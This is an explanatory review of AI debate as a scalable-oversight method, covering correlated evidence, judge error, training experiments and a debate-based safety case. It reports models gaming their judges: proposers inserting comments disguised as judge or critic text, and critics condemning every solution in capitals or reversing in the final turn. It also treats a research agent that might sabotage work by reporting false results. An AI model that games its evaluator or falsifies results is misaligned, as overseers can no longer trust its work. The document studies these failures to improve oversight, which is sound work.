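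Repeated success can also make a source look worse. Suppose one instrument tests two different predictions of a hypothesis, each of which holds 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. The instrument has a 50% chance of working, and a broken one reports positive 80% of the time whether or not the prediction holds. If the hypothesis starts at 50%, the first positive report raises it to 55%, but the second lowers it to 53%. Both predictions were unlikely to hold even if the hypothesis is true, so two positive reports mostly suggest that the instrument is broken. Two positive reports from separate instruments would have raised the hypothesis to 60%. A judge should be similarly wary of a prover whose method supports every claim it is used to test.

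These exceptions depend on how unreliable sources behave. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) finds that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random, although when sources can be partly independent, more independence still doesn't always mean stronger confirmation. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that both models treat an unreliable source's reports as completely irrelevant, and proposes an alternative. Osimani and Landes say in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that how one models unreliability affects what agreeing results show.

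A debater trained to win is probably more like a biased source than a random one. If a broken source always reports support, a is 1 and Bovens and Hartmann's inequality always holds, so a second source is always better. Asking a prover for varied evidence is therefore a sensible default.

### The 2025 voting construction

The June 2025 version of prover-estimator debate relied on independence directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it to show that even arguments with many necessary steps could be made stable. They assumed that each judgement in the argument has s independent pieces of evidence behind it. Each piece has to agree with the truth with probability above

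$$1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4n}$$

whatever the other pieces turn out to be, where n is the length of the question and ε is the largest error that the estimator may make about a subclaim.

The construction is a simplified form of John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

1. Replace each judgement with a majority vote among κ independent pieces of evidence.
2. Carry out each step at the lowest level on the results of these votes.
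3. Make κ copies of every step, each with fresh evidence, and pass the majority result up to the next level.
4. Repeat until the top.

A chain of ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of error, has about a 35% chance of holding. If each step instead rests on a majority vote among seventeen independent pieces of evidence, each with the same 10% chance of error, a vote goes wrong about once in 87,000 times, and the chain fails about once in 8,700.

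The method needs a lot of evidence, because s, the number of independent pieces behind each judgement, has to be κ to the power d. With seventeen votes (κ) and three levels (d), that is 4,913 pieces. For a question of 1,000 bits and an ε of 10%, each piece may also be wrong at most once in 40,000 times. The theorem therefore does not cover a typical cumulative case, where single items are weak.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues admitted that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", so asking the judge more questions won't establish it. The July 2026 revision drops the construction. The new definition of stability allows errors to be correlated, and voting then makes a chain more fragile. To make one step fail, the estimator needs to treat only nine of the seventeen pieces behind it as wrong, and it can spread the probability of error across all possible sets of nine. For the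 chain of ten steps, this raises ρ from 10 to 18.9.

### How much damage correlation can do

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, works out what happens to the 2025 construction when the evidence isn't independent. Its author says that nobody who works on debate protocols has checked it.

The post describes a hypothetical blind spot, such as an upstream source that every item secretly relies on. If the blind spot occurs in 5% of debates and makes every item wrong, each item has an error rate of 5%, the same as on an honest list. But the majority is also wrong 5% of the time, however long the list is. If the errors were independent, a majority of eleven items would be wrong about six times in a million.

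The post also measures how much correlation reduces the value of a long list. If every pair of items has the same correlation c, the share of wrong items among n has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)c\bigr)$$

Without correlation, the last factor would be 1. So n correlated items vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

This can't exceed 1/c, however large n is. If c is 0.01, a thousand items count as about 91 independent ones, and ten billion count as no more than 100.

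The effective number may overstate how safe the list is. If 100 items were independent and each had a 5% error rate, a majority of them would practically never be wrong. But a c of 0.01 is compatible with a blind spot that makes half the items in a long list wrong about once in 430 debates. Variance measures how much the share of wrong items typically moves, and is a poor guide to rare cases in which many items are wrong together.

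For the worst case, the post uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a known mean and variance can rise far above its mean. For a very long list, the chance that at least half of the items are wrong is at most

$$\frac{c\,p(1-p)}{c\,p(1-p)+\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}$$

This ceiling is valid, but the post wrongly claims that a blind spot that ruins every item reaches it. Ruining just over half the items is enough to overturn a majority. Suppose the blind spot ruins 51 out of 101 items, a different random 51 each time. It can then occur in 9.9% of debates while each item keeps its error rate of 5%, so the majority is wrong nearly twice as often as when all the items fail together. Stability gives the same figure, since ρ is 1.98 for 101 good items under majority rule, and 1.98 times 5% is 9.9%.

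The next table gives the worst possible result for a very long list in which each item has a 5% error rate.

| Error correlation (c) | Effective number of items, at most | Worst-case chance that the majority fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3% |
| 0.47 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% |

When c is above about 0.47, more correlation improves the worst case, because more of the errors fall on lists that have already lost their majority. Cantelli's ceiling doesn't reflect this improvement, and at a c of 1 it gives 19%, almost four times the true figure.

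At the error rate the 2025 theorem requires for a 1,000-bit question, a blind spot that could ruin a whole vote would do so only once in 40,000 votes. The post's warning matters more for ordinary evidence, which has error rates of several percent and is the kind people would mostly want to use debate on.

### Correlated errors and a mistaken rule

The revised stability condition allows the errors in subclaims to be correlated in any way, and ρ already accounts for the effect of this correlation. But depending on how the prover words the subclaims, correlation can also make the combining rule wrong, and stability does not prevent this.

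Suppose the prover lists a hundred analyses of one dataset, each worded as "this analysis is right about the drug", and the agreed rule is that the drug works if more than half of these subclaims are true. If the dataset has a 5% chance of being corrupt, and corruption would make every analysis wrong, the estimator can give a joint distribution with a 95% chance that all the subclaims are true and a 5% chance that none are. This matches an opening estimate of 95%, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check, even though the subclaims are perfectly correlated.

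The prover might instead write "this analysis favours the drug". The judge can confirm this for all hundred analyses, even if the dataset is corrupt. Suppose the estimator honestly estimates only a 50% chance that the drug works, because the dataset looks suspicious. The hundred subclaims are certainly true, so the rule gives a verdict of 1. The prover calls the opening estimate too low and gains half a point times the weight of that round. If the estimator doubts the analyses to avoid this, it loses when the judge confirms one. Either way, the estimator is penalised for a reasonable doubt about the dataset.

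This doesn't contradict the soundness theorem, which assumes that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim. The prover's second wording breaks that assumption, and no payoff depends on whether it holds. Li and colleagues' random draws rely on the same assumption. Drawing more analyses doesn't help Bob, because each one does favour the drug.

If the debaters know about the dataset, they can repair the rule by adding a subclaim. The drug then counts as effective if the dataset is sound *and* more than half of the prover's hundred analyses favour the drug. The estimator can put its doubt on the dataset without losing anything. When all the subclaims are true, ρ rises only modestly, from 2 to 3, and in the protocol with random draws a third of the draws would go to the dataset.

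### Finding out what the items share

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how else to establish independence in general. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* suggests, among other things, debating independence as a separate claim. Such a debate would be harder for the prover, who would have to rule out everything two studies might share, than for the opponent, who only has to name what they do share, which the judge can often look up. A practical rule would treat items as independent until the opponent names a common source. That rule fails when both debaters suspect a common flaw but neither can say what it is, which is the situation that makes obfuscated arguments work.

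The forum post warns that a prover who has to argue for independence can face a regress. The prover might point to separate teams, funders and patients, but these are evidence too, and could all come from one careless registry. The regress can end in practice, since a judge may be able to confirm directly that two trials enrolled different patients, though that rules out only one of the things the trials might have in common.

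*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* proposes estimating c from past debates with the same prover, and not relying on a vote when the upper bound from Cantelli's inequality is too high. With a 5% error rate, it takes about 40,000 checked pairs to distinguish a c of 0.01 from zero by two standard errors. Ten checks in one debate give 45 pairs, so about 900 debates would be enough. That many is feasible during training, but a patient debater could build up a clean record first, an objection raised in the post. An estimate from debates about software may also be of little use for debates about drugs. And the method requires the judge to recognise a wrong item when checking it, which the judge failed to do with the hundred analyses.

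Requiring different kinds of source works without any past record. Suppose a hundred items come from five independent sources, twenty from each, and the items from one source are either all right or all wrong. If each source has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least three sources fail, which happens 0.12% of the time. The effective number of independent items is five. Another 900 items from the same five sources wouldn't change that number or the 0.12% error rate, so the judge should ask for more sources before asking for more items.

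A prover can evade the requirement by picking sources that only look different, such as five laboratories that all bought the same contaminated reagent. The requirement still makes cheating harder, because the prover needs one hidden flaw that affects most of the sources.

### The judge as a shared source

The same judge evaluates every item on a list. A judge who thinks that an improved blood marker proves that patients live longer will approve a hundred trials for the same bad reason, and spot-checking more trials only repeats the mistake. Varied evidence helps only if the judge can evaluate some of it without relying on that misconception.

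Spot checks already depended on the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions. Geoffrey Irving, writing for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), turns this assumption into a rule of debate. Bob, the opponent, may replace the judge's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when any ε share of the answers is wrong.

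Letting Bob overrule the judge on a limited number of answers works well when the evidence is a lopsided vote. If 90 of 100 trials support a drug and Bob may overrule the judge on five of them, Alice still has 85 supporting trials. Correlation between the judge's errors gives Bob no further advantage, because the rule already lets him choose the errors that damage Alice's case most. The rule works less well for a chain of reasoning, because Bob can break the chain by overruling one answer.

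In these figures, the 5% is a share of the list itself. If it is instead a share of all the questions people normally face, Bob can overrule all of a hundred questions about one drug, because they are a tiny fraction of the total. A commenter made a similar objection using an oracle that can tell whether any computer program eventually stops. The answers relevant to one program are a negligible part of all the oracle's answers, so Bob could falsify all of them. Counting only the questions that come up in debates avoids this problem, but the debaters influence which questions those are.

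Bob also can't write down his choice for every possible question. The proposal is to save a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and ask Cliff about each question as it comes up, resetting him every time. The judge can check a random sample of questions to see whether Cliff overrules too often. But Cliff would have to work out in advance where people are unreliable, which Irving says could be very hard. It is also unclear how much of the result still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

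Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no answer key. One reply was to give a sample of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often the ordinary judges disagree with them. This misses any mistake that the experts share with the judges. The other reply was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The result is roughly the highest error rate the system can guard against while still making useful progress, and people may be wrong more often than that.

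## What experiments have tested

Only one experiment seems to have run prover-estimator debate, and its models didn't learn to play. Researchers had more success in 2026 with a simpler game, in which one model proposes a solution and another criticises it. No published experiment appears to have tested share claims with random spot checks, or debates on questions settled by many weak pieces of evidence together. Li and colleagues support their random-draw protocol only with proofs.

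### The trial of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. In each debate, the prover defended the claim that a certain answer was right. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Two much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

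Training ran for up to 100 rounds, each with three debates per question. The estimator was updated after every round to reduce the squared error of its probabilities, and the prover was updated after every fifth round by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's error kept fluctuating, with at best a slight early gain over a run without training, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the starting model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the larger one took four days to train. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim doesn't represent the main claim, and the second has little to do with the first. The estimator gives about 50% at every level, even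 when it is given the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way gradient-based training works, and call it structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they used small models, which they list as a limitation, and payoffs can't do much for a prover that can't write relevant subclaims. They also announced two baselines, a single model that answers directly and ordinary recursive debate, but give no results for either, so it's possible that the same models would have failed at any kind of debate.

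The labels may also have been a problem. Guan and Hou describe using the ruling on the last claim to label the claims above it and to decide whether the main answer was right. A single item can't settle a cumulative case, so labels passed up this way would often be wrong. They do report that the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

They also trained the estimator directly on these labels instead of on the protocol's payoffs. They kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the trial doesn't show whether an estimator can handle a flaw that nobody can find. They propose leaving that test until last, after making the labels reliable, collecting coherent breakdowns and training the estimator alone until its error falls.

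### Training a proposer against a critic

Before 2025, experiments mostly tested whether a debate helps the judge pick the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) lists five that measured success this way. In one of them, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters but assigned each a side, so the experiment can't show whether training teaches a model to choose the right answer itself.

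In *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells and colleagues (2026) had a proposer write its own solution to a competition maths problem, a critic attack the solution, and a weaker judge decide whether to accept it. They gave the debaters unequal roles partly because of prover-estimator debate, but their critic writes objections and states no probabilities. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge.

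The proposer's accuracy on unseen problems rose during training. It ended up between the accuracies of two other models, one trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic and one trained on the correct answers. With a stronger judge, the differences between the methods disappeared. The results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues admit that they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

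Meanwhile, in the longer version of the game, where each side speaks twice, the weak judge began to reject correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution was correct, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version at Google DeepMind on harder problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a fixed judge, the weaker Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

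| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. After the peak, accuracy without a critic fell while the reward kept rising, a pattern called reward hacking, but accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. This difference matters more in practice than the peak itself, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training and so need a method that doesn't deteriorate.

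Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge or the critic had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A spot check without an opponent puts the judge in a similar position, because the judge examines an item in the prover's words. Drawing items at random stops the prover from choosing which one the judge sees, but the prover can still write every item to mislead.

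#### Critics that object to everything

The critic exploited the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. In their summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. They can tolerate a critic that lies because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training.

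In both experiments, the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right. Prover-estimator debate removes this incentive in theory. An estimator who calls a sound subclaim improbable loses when the judge confirms it, and one who states only numbers can't use capital letters to sway the judge. The critics' behavior in these experiments is some of the best evidence that prover-estimator debate is worth trying. It also shows how much the method depends on the judge, because a prover who can persuade the judge to confirm a false subclaim makes an honest estimator lose.

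In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately, but made slow progress when it had to convince the judge of the true verdict. The classification task resembles an estimator's, though it calls for a yes or no instead of a probability, and the training used an answer key. The result suggests that Guan and Hou's estimator failed for reasons that better labels and a more capable model could remove.

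*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former competitive debater, recommends that AI debate adopt two rules from American policy debate. Closing speeches may not introduce new arguments, and the side that has to prove its case speaks last. The post reports no experiment. In the comments, David Africa, who used to debate and judge in competitions, thought human debating was more useful as a guide to what goes wrong. Judges in human competitions reward buzzwords and very fast speech, so debaters learn to use both.

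#### Do more turns or a trained critic help?

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training more cheaply by sampling several responses and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debated programming tasks, puzzles and formal proofs before weaker judges. Where this selection led to responses that exploited the judge, extra rounds of debate reduced the problem. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that letting the proposer reply to the critic helped when they had weakened the judge, but not with their standard judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debates without any training, found no benefit from replies at all. Together these results suggest that extra turns help mainly when training pressure has started to mislead the judge. (The extra turns are more discussion of the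 same solution, so they don't test the depth of a recursive debate.)

The evidence conflicts on whether the critic has to learn as well as the proposer. Gould and colleagues got about the same improvement by optimising the proposer against a fixed critic as by optimising both sides. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The two studies used different tasks and methods, and selecting from a handful of samples can't produce a strategy that the original model would almost never try. The theoretical guarantee for prover-estimator debate does depend on an estimator that adapts to the prover.

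### What the theorists recommend

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the features of their protocol that they think should carry over to language models. They don't expect experimenters to copy the protocol exactly. The table compares the listed features with the two published papers that give the most detail.

| Recommended feature | Guan and Hou | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The prover breaks claims down and chooses where to continue | Yes, with poor breakdowns | No subclaims |
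| The estimator expresses its uncertainty | Yes, as probabilities | No, the critic writes objections |
| The prover earns a reward for predicting which way the estimates are inconsistent | No, rewards came from the judge's labels | No |
| The judge checks the last estimate | Yes | No, the judge rules on the whole solution |
| The prover leads and the estimator responds | Five estimator updates per prover update | Both roles learn at the same time |

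Neither experiment included the consistency reward, which penalizes an estimator for contradicting itself. Updating the estimator more often than the prover is a rough way to approach the theorem's Stackelberg equilibrium, but five updates won't achieve this if the estimator learns nothing from them.

Experimenters also have to decide where the probabilities come from. They can have the model write down a number, read off how likely it is to answer "true", or ask it many times and count the answers, as Kenton and colleagues did with their judge's votes. Eight answers are too few for an estimator, because a model that is 90% sure of a subclaim would say "true" all eight times in 43% of cases. The estimate would then be 100%, and a prover who called that too high would gain 0.1 on average.

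Under the July 2026 rules, the estimator must give a joint distribution over the subclaims, not just a probability for each. In principle, a model could mark the subclaims true or false one after another, with each mark depending on the earlier ones. Multiplying the likelihoods of the marks gives the probability of that combination. Experimenters would then average over many such lists to get the marginal probability of a single subclaim. Guan and Hou's estimator gave each subclaim its own probability, so it could not represent the possibility that exactly one of ten was false without specifying which.

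The number of debates needed is probably not the obstacle. Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps of 512 debates each cost $250, or about half a cent per debate. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.3, as they did for the function with one hidden flaw, it takes about 24,000 debates to distinguish the 1/256 guaranteed for three levels of two-thirds majorities from zero by two standard errors. Those debates would cost about $115 at that price, although real prover-estimator debates would be longer and training needs more than one such comparison.

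Random draws would be easier to test. For a majority vote, an ordinary program can play the opponent in Li and colleagues' protocol, so an experiment would need to train only the prover. A first test could use questions where the researchers know which items are valid, and include lists that are padded or whose items share a source. Competition maths is unsuitable because its solutions are mostly chains of dependent steps.

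### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument is that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at it implies being mostly honest, that the agent stays honest once in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors.

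For the first part, developers need evidence that neither debater has a much better strategy left to find. Kenton and colleagues gathered some of this evidence by pitting debaters from different stages of training against each other. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, and neither improved consistently after that. But models can also stop improving because training is stuck. Guan and Hou's prover, for example, hardly changed and played badly.

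Theorems about completeness and soundness address the second part, but experiments have to check their assumptions. For prover-estimator debate, these include a judge who rules correctly, an estimator that responds well, and arguments that are stable and within the prover's knowledge. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of honesty. Even the model that Kenton and colleagues trained on correct answers got almost a quarter of the unseen problems wrong, presumably because it couldn't solve them. A better test would compare a debater's claims with what it can be shown to know.

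Kenton and colleagues came somewhat closer to this by instructing the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned habit of deception. The test also doesn't show whether the model would stay honest in use, which is the sketch's third requirement. To meet the fourth, a company would have to know how many false results its research can tolerate, including when they all occur in the same project.
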